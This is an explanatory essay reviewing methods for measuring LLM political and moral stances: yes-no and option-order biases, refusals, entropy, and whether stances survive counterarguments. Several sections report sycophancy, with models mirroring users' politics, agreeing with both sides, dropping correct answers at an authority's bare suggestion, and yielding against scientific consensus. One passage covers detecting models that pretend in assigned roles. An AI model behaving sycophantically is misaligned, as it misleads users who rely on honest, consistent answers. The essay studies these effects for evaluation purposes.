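A consistent respondent who answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" should answer "no" to "Do you oppose?" *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested this on ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million answers sampled at temperature 1. The main results cover 18 of the dilemmas.

With extended reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" almost every time, whichever way the question was worded. It chose a given action 91 percentage points less often when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Pooling the actions it chose under the two wordings would therefore give high entropy, even though the model gave the same one-word answer nearly every time.

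The word "no" was also the last option on the page, so the model might have preferred either the word or the position. Huang separated them by printing the options in both orders. If d₁ is the difference with "yes" first and d₂ is the difference with "no" first, then:

effect of the word = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

effect of the position = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

For Sonnet 4.5, the word accounted for −0.70 of the difference and the position for −0.21, which implies that the difference was still −0.49 when "no" came first. Reversing the order alone would have revealed only the position effect, the smaller of the two.

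Some models had a bias that neither reversal could expose. Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna showed a difference of only −0.08 in the yes-no format, which made it appear to be one of the more consistent models. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and varied which letter meant which, the model chose a course of action 42 points more often if choosing it meant affirming the question than if it meant denying it.

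These effects are largest where the model is close to evenly balanced. Huang describes them with a logistic curve, σ, which converts any number into a probability:

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is the model's stance on a dilemma, from −1 to 1, m is how far the question format shifts the model toward one choice, and s measures how gradually the model moves from one side to the other. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. On a balanced dilemma (θ = 0), reversing the question moves the probability of one choice from 27% to 73%. On a more settled one (θ = 0.8), it moves the probability only from 95% to 99%. A model that passes a consistency check on settled dilemmas may therefore fail it on the balanced ones that matter for a study of ambiguity.

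Turning on extended reasoning brought Sonnet 4.5's difference 70 points closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the effect of position, but the effect of the word remained.

Reversals in political tests are harder to write, because the new question isn't always the opposite of the old one. Alali and colleagues paired "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with a question about whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs. Someone who supports two states can consistently answer "yes" to both. Reversing a familiar questionnaire item may also make it unfamiliar. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi (2026) found that inverting questions moved most models' scores in unexpected directions, and suggested that the models may have recognised the original items from their training data.

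### Option order

The order of the options can produce what looks like an ideology. Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 sets of random responses to the Political Compass Test website to work out how the test scores answers. On the social scale, which runs from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian), a model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36. Averaging over both orders cancels this effect, so always picking "strongly agree" must score about −4.36.

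*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) rejects the "spinning arrow" comparison, partly because political tests are unlikely to order their options in a way that matches an ideology. The Political Compass Test is at least a partial exception. Most models score as left-wing and libertarian on it, and a tendency to agree or to pick the last option could produce the libertarian part of that result.

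But option order only partly explains the leaning of larger models. After balancing the order, Debevc and colleagues found that the largest Gemma model's most likely answer was left-wing or libertarian on about 70% of statements, compared with 50% for a model that ignored the content.

The smallest Gemma model scored exactly at that 50% level. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on nearly 80% of statements, but its answers cancelled out, so its overall score was close to the centre. Balancing the order removes a false leaning, but a model with strong answers in both directions can then be mistaken for a moderate one.

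Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, built a questionnaire that makes this mistake easier to detect. It covers issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as whether to phase out nuclear power. Each item presents two opposed statements and a five-point scale from support for one to support for the other, with indifference in the middle, so a respondent can't support both. The statements appear in both orders.

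On a scale from 1 to 5 between two statements, a consistent respondent who marks 2 should mark 4 when the statements swap places. Suppose a model marks 5 both times because it favours whichever statement comes last. On a common scale, its answers become 5 and 1, which average to 3, the same score as a model that is indifferent both times. Researchers can distinguish the two models only by looking at each order separately.

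Nikolaev found that models rarely declared neutrality and were often incoherent, but when they did take stances, they agreed with each other remarkably closely. Incoherence may therefore depend on the issue, in which case an average over the whole questionnaire would misrepresent both the issues where models have a stable stance and those where they don't.

The order of questions in a list can also affect answers. For 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to 5 for their long-term effects. Each chatbot received the same prompt twice a day in new conversations, and the order of the actions changed daily.

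Two answers to the same prompt differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average for the Claude and Gemini configurations and by 0.55 for Mistral. Answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more. Vasilyev attributes this increase mainly to the new order, since one more day of news should hardly change a judgment about actions taken months or years earlier. The effect of order was smaller than the sampling noise, and few judgments changed sign. Two different configurations gave the same action opposite signs in only 4.3% of same-day comparisons.

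### Forced choice

When a format excludes "undecided", an undecided model can produce either high or low entropy. Suppose a model would answer "undecided" all 20 times if it could. Required to choose, it might give ten answers for the death penalty and ten against, or 20 against because one consideration slightly favours that side each time. The entropy would be 1 bit in the first case and zero in the second.

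*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) used this format on a large scale, giving models 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. The prompt limited the models' responses to a vote of "for" or "against", although the Spanish version also allowed them to abstain. The models' votes most closely resembled those of left-wing and centre-left parties.

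The study measured certainty by dividing the probability of the more likely word by the combined probability of "for" and "against", which gives a value from 0.5 to 1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, two older OpenAI models, scored close to 1 on most motions. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models have strong and stable ideological commitments.

A figure close to 1 shows that one word was much more likely than the other under that prompt. Rescaling the probabilities to two words leaves out any third answer and can leave out refusals, so the figure doesn't show how often the model would have given those responses. If the prompt rules out abstaining, the probability of abstaining is low because the model follows instructions, whatever its attitude to the motion.

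Two other results in the study are better evidence about commitment. The OpenAI models rarely changed their votes when Chen and colleagues paraphrased the prompt, which supports a stable stance. But GPT-4o mini was noticeably less likely to support motions when the prompt attributed them to a right-wing party, even though the text was the same. A vote can therefore be nearly certain under one prompt and still depend on something other than the policy.

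Adding a middle option might not solve the problem, because the models in Nikolaev's study rarely chose the one they were given. In a smaller English-only test by Debevc and colleagues, having models write a free-text reply to each statement before choosing an option also systematically changed their scores.

### Refusals left out of the count

Many studies discard refusals before they calculate anything. Suppose 20 requests for a view on the death penalty produce 12 refusals, 6 answers against it and 2 in favour. Without the refusals, the model appears to oppose the death penalty 75% of the time, with an entropy of 0.81 bits, even though it declined most of the requests.

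Counting refusals as another category gives 1.295 bits, but this figure mixes two kinds of variation. If r is the share of refusals, they can be separated:

total entropy = entropy of refusing or answering + (1 − r) × entropy of stance among the answers

In the example, most of the variation comes from whether the model answers, which contributes 0.97 bits, while the stances it takes contribute 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.32 bits. A researcher should report the refusal rate and the split among the remaining answers separately, because a single entropy total doesn't distinguish them.

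Dropping refusals distorts the results most when refusals depend on the side the model would have taken. If a model opposes the death penalty in ten responses and refuses whenever it would have supported it, the answers left after dropping refusals are unanimous. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) notes more generally that a bias measure based on the content of answers can't detect unequal refusals if researchers filter them out first.

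There is evidence that refusals depend on the question. *Poli-Bias* (2026) reports tests of seven open models on paired prompts about international conflicts. The share of full refusals ranged from zero for Mistral Small 3.2 to 22.2% for Qwen3.5-122B. In 18.0% of pairs, the Qwen model fully refused only one of the two versions.

Whether a model answers can also depend on which politician the question names. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Haiku declined to estimate opinions of Kamala Harris but not of Donald Trump. Analysts had to leave some models out of each comparison, and the remaining models may have been unusually willing to make predictions.

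Refusals can be rare. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of writing assistance during Sweden's 2026 election, treated refusals as a separate category and found 1,301 in 146,350 outputs (0.9%). Discarding so few would barely change the overall results, but they could still matter if most concerned one issue. Some methods leave no refusals to count, such as Vasilyev's, which repeated a run in a new conversation whenever a chatbot refused to give scores.

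### First-word probabilities and written answers

Reading the probabilities of the option letters takes less compute than sampling, but it relies on the model beginning its answer with a letter. If the model begins with "Sure" or "As an AI" instead, the most probable letter may not match the answer it goes on to write.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's most probable option letter differed from the option it chose in a full written answer. They tested six post-trained models on 414 opinion questions from OpinionQA and trained a classifier to identify the option chosen in each written answer. The letter and the written answer differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest.

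Refusals caused much of the disagreement between written answers and letter probabilities. The smallest Llama 2 model refused up to 51.4% of the questions in its written answers, although its most probable letter often corresponded to a substantive answer. Instructing models to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement for five of the six models but didn't eliminate it.

Including an example answer in the prompt could increase a model's bias toward one letter. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the most probable letter from the largest Llama 2 model was C about 85% of the time, compared with about 32% when the prompt told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were distributed more evenly. Someone who read only the letters would have found very little spread and might have attributed that uniformity to the model's opinions.

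Wang and colleagues also put each question to the models with the options in ten different orders. They always took the most probable next token, so all the entropy came from the order. The smallest Llama 2 model's entropy was 1.19 for the letters and 0.41 for the written answers. The written answers were more consistent than the letters for five of the six models.

Part of that advantage may come from refusals, since a model that refuses under all ten orders counts as perfectly consistent. But *Look at the Text* (2024) reports further tests in which written answers were more robust to changes in the prompt. The two methods were about equally robust only where the letter usually matched the text.

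These models are several generations old, and newer ones probably follow formatting instructions more reliably. A researcher can check this by comparing the two methods on a small sample. Written answers also avoid some of the biases of yes-no questions. When Huang let models state their decisions in their own words, the models committed to a course of action in 97.5% of responses, and their stances correlated well (0.87) with their ratings of the same options.

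### Whether inconsistency means the model has no view

Inconsistent answers may mean that the model has no view to measure. Alali and colleagues cite an argument by Lunardi and colleagues that a model whose answers change between wordings may not understand the concepts involved, and that consistent answers may show a genuine leaning. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) gives this interpretation some support, reporting that all nine models tested changed their answers after alterations that don't affect people.

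Another interpretation is that the model's view depends on the context. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people are under pressure to be coherent because they belong to political groups and have reputations to protect, while models face no such pressure. It therefore treats a measured position as the one a model expresses in a particular role, such as a voter or a judge.

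Some changes in context have predictable effects, which is hard to explain if the model understands nothing. Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (2026) reports a study in which all 21 models tested moved towards the user's political leaning. Bianchi found that examples in the user's message shifted models' answers in the expected direction, most reliably in newer and larger models. In Alali and colleagues' study, models asked about a dispute between two countries tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used.

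Sometimes a model gives different answers in two formats because the questions are about different things, not because its view has changed. For *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), two annotators examined 30 cases in which three ways of prompting a model about politicians' social media posts produced different stances. Of the 90 responses, they found that 3 were labelled wrongly and 22 expressed only weak agreement or disagreement. They also checked whether responses were about an action or the people involved, since a model might support a policy while criticising the politician who proposed it.

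The two interpretations make different predictions, so the cause of the change can help decide between them. If a model switches sides on the death penalty when the options are reordered, that counts against a settled view, because the order is irrelevant to the issue. If it switches when the prompt describes a country with unreliable courts, it may be applying a consistent principle to different circumstances. Adapting to a user's politics is an intermediate case, because it is systematic but gives no reason to think that the model holds the position without that user.

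### A worked design with 400 answers

A researcher can measure how much of the spread in a model's answers comes from the procedure by deliberately varying the procedure. Suppose the question is whether the state should keep the death penalty for murder. The researcher writes ten wordings, five proposing to keep it and five proposing to abolish it, and lists the options in two orders. The researcher then sends each of the 20 resulting prompts to the model 20 times, in new conversations and at a fixed temperature, which gives 400 responses.

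The options include "undecided", and the researcher codes every response as for the death penalty, against it, neutral or a refusal. The researcher should send the 400 requests in random order over a short period. Vasilyev identified three changes to chatbot services within one month that left little or no trace in the interface. If the researcher tested each wording in a different week, such a change could look like an effect of wording.

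The table shows four invented models. Each gives 200 answers for the death penalty and 200 against, so each has a pooled entropy of 1 bit. Splitting that entropy into parts, as in the earlier six-wording example, shows how the models differ.

| Model | Answers in favour, out of each batch of 20 | Sampling (bits) | Wording (bits) | Order (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in every batch | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
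| B | 20 in one order, 0 in the other | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | 20 under five wordings, 0 under the other five | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| D | 16 and 12 in the two orders under five wordings, 8 and 4 under the rest | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Answers to an identical prompt differ only because of sampling. The difference between two batches with the same wording but opposite option orders measures the effect of order. The difference between wordings, averaged over both orders, measures the effect of wording. If the five wordings under which model C favours the death penalty are the ones that propose keeping it, the model is agreeing with whatever the prompt proposes.

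In this design, chance alone would produce about 0.02 bits each for wording and order, so model D's 0.03 bits for order would be weak evidence of an order effect on its own. Comparing all 200 answers in one order with all 200 in the other is a more sensitive test. Model D favours the death penalty in 60% of answers in one order and 40% in the other, a difference of 20 points with a standard error of about 5 points. Within a single wording, the same difference would have a standard error of about 14 points and could easily be due to chance.

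The researcher should compare refusals in the same way. Suppose 60 of the 400 responses are refusals, 50 of them under the wordings that propose keeping the death penalty. The refusal rate is then 25% for those wordings and 5% for the others, which is itself a wording effect. It also makes the remaining answers less comparable, because the model may have been more likely to refuse when it would have taken a particular side. The researcher should report the refusal rate for each wording next to the split among the answers.

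Sending one prompt 400 times would cost the same but could not reveal any of this. It estimates the answer distribution for that prompt very precisely, while the uncertainty about other prompts stays the same. For the average share in favour across possible wordings, the standard error is roughly:

√(B / m + S / n)

B is the variance between wordings, m is the number of wordings, S is the average sampling variance within a prompt, and n is the total number of answers. More samples reduce only S / n. For model D, B is 0.04 and S is 0.20, so ten wordings, each asked in both option orders, give a standard error of about 7 points. With a single prompt, m is 1 and option order adds to the variance, which raises B to 0.05 and the standard error to about 22 points, even with a million samples.

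Using only one prompt, the researcher might find that model D favours the death penalty 80% of the time, give or take 4 points, although its average over all the prompts is 50%. Models B and C would each give the same answer all 400 times.

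## Whether uncertain stances give way to argument

If varied answers are a sign of real uncertainty, they should help predict which stances a model will abandon. Suppose a model opposes the death penalty in 11 of 20 answers and school uniforms in all 20. If a researcher then gives it an argument for the other side of each question, it should be more likely to change its stance on the death penalty. If it changes both stances equally often, the 11–9 split is poor evidence that it was less certain about the death penalty. This test is useful because it checks entropy against something other than the answers used to calculate it.

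### Nineteen economic statements

In *Testing Conviction*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) tried this on political statements. They used 12 open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, eight left-leaning and four right-leaning. Right-leaning models are rare, so the researchers made three of the four by retraining left-leaning models on about 2,000 examples of right-wing preferences.

The statements were the 19 economic items in the Political Compass Test, such as "The rich are too highly taxed." Each model gave a short free-text opinion at temperature 0, and a second model classified it as agreement or disagreement. Another model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, then wrote arguments for and against each statement. It supported a statement by restating the claim with a rhetorical question meant to compel agreement, and opposed one by negating the claim and adding a rhetorical question that drew on stereotypes,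 consequences or moral judgments.

Kabir and colleagues treated a model's stance as stable if the model took the same side with and without the argument, and as unstable if it changed sides. Of the 228 stances (12 models on 19 statements), 117 were stable. The stable share was 48% for the left-leaning models and 58% for the right-leaning models. Stable stances didn't always match a model's overall politics, since about a tenth of the left-leaning models' stances were both right-wing and stable.

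Kabir and colleagues then sampled ten answers to each statement without presenting any argument, and grouped the answers by meaning to compute their semantic entropy. They expected higher entropy on the statements where a model had changed sides.

They measured the match with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen unstable stance has higher entropy than a randomly chosen stable one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every unstable stance has higher entropy than every stable one. With nine unstable stances and ten stable ones, there are 90 pairs to compare, so an AUROC of 0.78 means entropy puts about 70 of them in the right order.

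The highest AUROC was 0.78, and most models scored above 0.6.

### What the 0.78 rests on

The 0.78 score is from the best of 12 models, each tested on only 19 statements. If entropy were unrelated to stability, scores based on nine unstable stances and ten stable ones would have a standard error of about 0.14. The best of 12 such scores would average about 0.72 and reach 0.78 roughly one time in five.

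The scores above 0.6 are better evidence, although each is weak on its own. If entropy were unrelated to stability and the 12 scores were independent, seven or more of them would exceed 0.6 only about 1% of the time. The scores aren't fully independent, because every model answered the same statements and some models are closely related. Still, there is probably a modest link between entropy and stability.

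The meaning of the link is less clear, because Kabir and colleagues used their own labels as the correct answers when they scored entropy, and then cited the entropy scores as validation of the labels. The AUROC shows that the labels and entropy partly agree, but neither has been compared with independent evidence of conviction.

The labels also come from temperature 0, where only the more probable side appears. Suppose a model takes one stance 55% of the time and another 95% of the time, and an argument reduces the odds of each by the same factor. If the first falls from 55% to 35%, the second falls only from 95% to 89%, so at temperature 0 the model changes sides only on the first question. Some association between entropy and changing sides would therefore appear even if arguments reduced the odds of every stance equally.

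Comparing whole answer distributions would avoid having to label each result "changed" or "unchanged". *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that uses the Wasserstein distance to calculate how far a piece of text moves a model's answers towards a target distribution. In the example, the first stance would move by 20 points and the second by 6.

The wording of the counterarguments is another problem. Each one negates the original claim, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it is given could accept both "The rich are too highly taxed" and its opposite. It would then count as unstable even if the reasons in the argument had no effect. Testing the negated claim without an argument would show how often this happens.

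One of the study's examples shows a problem with the entropy scores. When a model responded to "Protectionism is sometimes necessary in trade", one answer began by calling protectionism a controversial topic, another accepted that it can be necessary, and a third disagreed. Kabir and colleagues classified the set as "confabulation", Farquhar and colleagues' term for arbitrary, made-up answers. The second and third answers conflict, but the method also counts the first as a sign of instability, even though acknowledging a dispute may be exactly what a user needs.

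Entropy also can't rank stances whose entropy is zero. More than half the combinations of question and persona that Jang and colleagues tested with GPT-4o had zero entropy, and the average across all combinations was only 9% of the maximum. If some of the zero-entropy stances would give way to an argument and others wouldn't, repeated sampling could not show which.

### From belief to stability

Kabir and colleagues also tested whether models kept their stances when told to answer as a left-leaning or right-leaning person. They called a model consistent on a statement if it had a stable stance in at least one of the three conditions (its normal role and the two assigned ones) and never had stable stances on opposite sides. The models were consistent on 58% to 95% of statements.

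This rule is lenient, because a model would still be consistent on about 59% of statements if half of all stances were stable and the labels were random. The rate of outright contradiction is more informative. Chance would produce stable stances on opposite sides for about 28% of statements, while the worst models in the study contradicted themselves this way on 16%.

In the paper's more detailed figures, stances that survived an argument (the stable ones) were somewhat more likely to survive other kinds of pressure, though the results varied widely between models. When the eight left-leaning models had to answer as a right-leaning person, an average of 58% of their stable left-wing stances stayed on the left, compared with 46% of their unstable ones. After the retraining on right-wing preferences, about 38% of stable left-wing stances and 25% of unstable ones stayed on the left.

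The study's claims became more modest over time. It first appeared in April 2025 as *Do Words Reflect Beliefs?* The next version, *Testing Conviction*, used the labels "true" and "performative", and its stated aim was to distinguish genuine alignment from performance. It also tested whether models were pretending when they played a role. GPT-4o judged whether each response came from a real partisan or a pretender, and the researchers checked how predictable the text was and applied a lie detector to the models' internal activity. None of these tests worked well. GPT-4o recognised only about a tenth of the cases in which a left-leaning model was pretending to be right-wing.

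Kabir and colleagues concluded from these failures that models have no internal ideological beliefs. This doesn't follow, because the models might have had beliefs the tests couldn't detect. By February 2026, they were using the labels "stable" and "unstable", describing the study as one of "stance stability", and had removed the appendix on pretending. They no longer claimed to separate genuine stances from performed ones. Their experiment can support the narrower claim about how a model's answers change under pressure.

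How stable a stance is may depend more on the model and the argument than on the question. In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) gave four models arguments for and against all 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, with ten runs in each condition. The models generally moved towards the argument they were given. One of the statements on which their stances changed most was that charity helps the disadvantaged better than social security does. Kabir and colleagues had used the same statement as their example of a stable stance.

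### Entropy and later changes of opinion

*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) found a link between entropy and opinion change without using temperature 0. In each conversation, two agents run by the same model discussed one of 12 topics, such as abortion, free will and whether pizza is better than sushi. A prompt gave each agent a starting opinion from −2 to 2. After each of five rounds, the researchers measured each agent's average opinion and entropy from the probabilities of the five possible answers.

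Agents with higher entropy later changed their opinions by more variable amounts. The correlation between entropy and the variance of the next change ranged from 0.38 for a small Llama model to 0.95 for a small Qwen model. High entropy therefore made an agent's next change harder to predict, but did not indicate its direction. Variance has to be calculated over a group of changes, and correlations between groups are usually higher than correlations between individual cases, so even a correlation of 0.95 doesn't mean that entropy almost perfectly predicts what one agent will do. Much of the variability in the changes was present regardless of entropy.

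An agent that changes its opinion may be returning to the model's default opinion on the topic rather than being persuaded by its partner. For most of the six models, that default was the strongest influence. For example, an agent assigned the view that climate change is unimportant may abandon it after one round because the model would not have expressed that view without the assignment. The partner's opinion mattered about as much as the default, or more, only in the two most capable models, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, whose opinions also moved least overall.

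Brockers and colleagues also used entropy to separate agents that almost always chose 0 from agents whose answers varied widely but averaged 0. Neutrality was mostly firm in the standard Mixtral, GPT-4o mini and Grok, and mostly spread out in Llama, Qwen and another version of Mixtral. If entropy predicts change, a firmly neutral agent should be harder to move than one with spread-out answers, although both look like moderates.

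Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested more directly whether uncertain models give in. They used multiple-choice questions in medicine, economics and business, each with a correct answer, rather than political questions. They asked most models each question 100 times and computed the entropy of the answers. In a separate conversation, the model chose from a shorter list of options. The researchers then suggested another option, which was always wrong, and asked for a final decision. The table shows how often the seven models switched on average.

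| Questions | All | Entropy of zero | Entropy above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Models generally switched more often when they had been uncertain. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B on economics, which switched on 7.0% of the questions it had always answered the same way and 77.2% of the rest. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the figures on economics were 5.5% and 21.9%. There were exceptions, such as Olmo 3.1 32B, which switched slightly less often on business questions when it had been uncertain.

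Entropy leaves much of the switching in the table unexplained. Leaving out every question with positive entropy lowers the average switching rate by only two or three points. On diagnosis, a suggestion with no argument led models to abandon 29% of the answers they had given all 100 times. Identical answers across repeated samples therefore don't reliably show that a model will keep its answer when challenged.

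Guo and colleagues attribute switching at zero entropy to a habit of pleasing the user, and the additional switching under uncertainty to gaps in knowledge. They compare these to two kinds of conformity in social psychology, going along with others to avoid conflict and going along because others may know better. Gaps in knowledge are harder to apply as an explanation to the death penalty, where answers may vary for other reasons.

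The evidence from health claims is even weaker. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, challenged four models on 12 claims, varying the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence. They could examine token probabilities for two of the models, Qwen and Llama. In Qwen, persuasion correlated with the gap between the model's stated confidence and the certainty implied by its token probabilities. In Llama, it correlated with how much the entropy changed during the challenge, which a researcher can't know in advance. Both correlations were just under 0.2, so each measure accounted for less than 4% of the variation in persuasion. All four models barely changed their positions on clearly false claims.

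### MillStone's test with arguments for both sides

Kabir and colleagues used short arguments generated by a model. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov used human-written arguments from the same Britannica debates as their questions. They added the arguments to the prompt as source material, as a search tool might. Some prompts had arguments for only one side, some had three for one side and one for the other, and some had equal numbers for each. They tested five models on every issue and four more on the ten issues where the first five disagreed most.

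Each model received an "open-mindedness" score from 0 to 100. A set of arguments counts towards the score only if it changes the model's most common stance, and it counts for more if the share of answers moves further. Changes caused by balanced arguments count three times as much as those from one-sided arguments. Across all 107 issues, Claude Opus 4 had the highest score, 7.14, and Llama 3.1 405B the lowest, 5.19. On the ten disputed issues, Grok 3 scored 10.58, ahead of GPT-4o mini at 9.40, while the smaller Grok 3 mini came last with 5.67.

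Opus 4's high score may be partly due to its refusals, which stopped once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. Going from refusing to answering changes the most common response, so it can raise the score even though the model had no earlier stance to abandon.

One result is what the entropy hypothesis would predict. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which split evenly on whether to take down historic statues, was easy to move in both directions. It favoured removal in all its answers after reading arguments for it and opposed removal in 97.2% after reading arguments against. When the arguments were mixed, it moved more easily towards removal. With three arguments for removal and one against, it favoured removal 93.3% of the time, but with the proportions reversed, it opposed removal only 59.4% of the time.

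Another result suggests that a model can answer unanimously without holding a firm stance. Given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law in every answer, so the entropy was zero. Adding a single argument in favour of the law reduced opposition to 6.7%. Entropy measured under one prompt may therefore reflect the arguments in that prompt more than any lasting view.

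Arguments didn't always move models in the expected direction. Those against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B 12.2% more favourable to a ban. Triedman and Shmatikov rank models by how far arguments move them, so their score doesn't show whether the stances with the most varied answers moved furthest. Their 90 answers per issue without arguments would be a good starting point for that comparison, and would give much more data than 19 statements.

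### Conviction, stubbornness or training

Kabir and colleagues assume that a genuine progressive would answer a challenge with a counterargument instead of giving in. Some committed people do respond this way, but persistence is a poor definition of belief. A person may sincerely oppose the death penalty and still change their mind after reading strong evidence that it saves lives. Another may keep the same opinion because they ignore everything said against it. If we judged conviction by persistence, we would conclude that only the second person had it.

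Persistence in a model can also come directly from training. Kaur attributes the models' firmness on claims about pornography and child abuse to safety training. Kabir and colleagues created their right-leaning group of models mostly through retraining, and it had a larger share of stable stances than the left-leaning group. A developer can apparently use a couple of thousand examples to produce stances that resist argument.

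The origin of a stance doesn't settle whether a model holds it, just as people can hold convictions they acquired from their upbringing. But because a model can acquire a stance without weighing the arguments, a stable stance isn't evidence that it has weighed them. To test that, a researcher would have to read the model's replies and check whether they answer the particular objection or repeat the first response.

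A change of stance can be equally hard to interpret, because the model may be responding to the argument or to the person making it. Responding to the person is usually called *sycophancy*, which *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines as aligning with a user's stated or implied views instead of reporting a neutral or objective view.

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, tested 13 recent models on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. Another model played a user who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or was undecided. In five-turn conversations, the user either kept asking for the model's opinion or argued without ever asking for it. The researchers called a model sycophantic on a topic if it ended up on the user's side both when the user agreed with the claim and when the user disagreed.

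The median model agreed with both of two opposing users on 50% of topics when they asked for its opinion and on 79% when they argued. Four of the nine large models mostly opposed the death penalty when asked, whichever side the user took, but only Kimi K2 still did when the user argued. Each condition had one conversation per topic, so some individual results may be due to chance. But a model that picked sides at random would agree with both users only 25% of the time.

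Not every model behaved this way. In arguments, Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored the user on 7.9% of topics and Kimi K2 on 23.7%. Nogueira and colleagues take this as evidence that sycophancy results from training and that developers can reduce it. But Haiku 4.5's rate is low partly because it takes the side opposite to the user's, which also makes its stance depend on who is asking, so the low rate doesn't necessarily make it the more thoughtful model.

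A model that weighs arguments should be harder to move when the case is weak. Several models gave way even on vaccines, climate change and evolution when the user argued against the scientific consensus, so agreeing with both users may not be a sign of open-mindedness, even though each presented real arguments. But Kaur found that the strength of an argument affected how often models moved towards it, so the content has some influence too.

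A test can isolate deference by leaving out the argument. Guo and colleagues' suggestions contained no reasons, and models were generally more likely to accept them when they came from "the attending physician" or "a panel of senior economists". *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) similarly measures how models' poll answers shift when the person asking states a party, and in another test has each model guess which answer that person wants before giving its own. The person stating a party offers no argument, so a shift that follows the party can't be due to a better one.

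A model's stated stance can also change more than its behaviour. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 72.7% of cases when the persuader used relevant information and in 65.7% when the persuader appealed to empathy. Its behaviour followed a different pattern and depended little on the persuasion technique, so researchers should test behaviour as well as stated beliefs.

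A model's training data almost certainly includes many statements that courts sometimes convict innocent people, so a user who mentions this gives the model no new information. If the model then stops supporting the death penalty, the reason may be only that the prompt made the argument more prominent, as Zaller and Feldman's theory would suggest for a survey respondent. A new fact, such as an invented country's record of wrongful convictions, would better test whether the model responds to evidence.

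A researcher could combine these checks in one experiment by sampling 50 answers to each question, recording the entropy, and then sampling 50 more after each of four additions: a strong argument, a weak one, a bare statement of the user's opinion, and an unrelated passage of the same length. To avoid the arithmetic effect at temperature 0, they would compare changes in the odds of each stance, not just count reversals. If high-entropy stances moved more than low-entropy ones after the strong argument but not after the other three additions, entropy would indicate openness to reasons. If they moved just as much after the unrelated passage, entropy would indicate only that the model's answers were easy to disturb.

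## Free-text answers to realistic political requests

People ask chatbots to explain political disputes or draft speeches, and rarely ask them to choose between listed options. The reply may run to several paragraphs and include arguments from both sides.

Researchers therefore need to measure how much the stance changes from answer to answer and whether each answer presents the opposing case. The table combines both measures for sets of 20 invented answers about the death penalty.

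| | Same stance every time | Stances split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer gives both sides | 20 texts set out both cases and choose neither (0 bits) | 10 texts weigh both cases and favour keeping it, 10 weigh both and favour abolition (1 bit) |
| Each answer gives one side | 20 texts argue only for abolition (0 bits) | 10 texts argue only for keeping it, 10 only for abolition (1 bit) |

Entropy is the same in both rows, so it can't show whether a reader would learn that the question is contested. A researcher can also report the share of answers that present the opposing case, which is 100% in the top row and 0% in the bottom row.

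### Majority stances on issues without consensus

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck et al., 2025) grades each text on a scale that partly captures both properties: only for, mostly for, neutral, mostly against or only against. Refusals are counted separately. "Mostly" means that the text overwhelmingly takes one side but briefly mentions the other.

To make the requests realistic, they extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They then combined every issue with 1,000 templates and sampled five answers to each request at temperature 1, for a total of 5,000 answers per issue. They tested eight models that were current in November 2024.

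Nearly all the issues lack a social consensus, but for every model, at least half the answers had the same grade on more than 70% of the issues. The number of such issues ranged from 156 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model to 180 for GPT-4o mini. Of GPT-4o mini's 180 issues, the majority grade was neutral on 69, favourable on 67 and unfavourable on 44.

Answers can vary widely even when one grade reaches a 50% majority. If half of a model's texts are neutral and the rest are split equally among the other four grades and refusals, the entropy is 2.16 bits out of a possible 2.58. The majority rule can also miss a strong leaning. If 45% of a model's texts are "only for" a proposal and 45% are "mostly for" it, no grade has a majority, although 90% of the texts favour the proposal.

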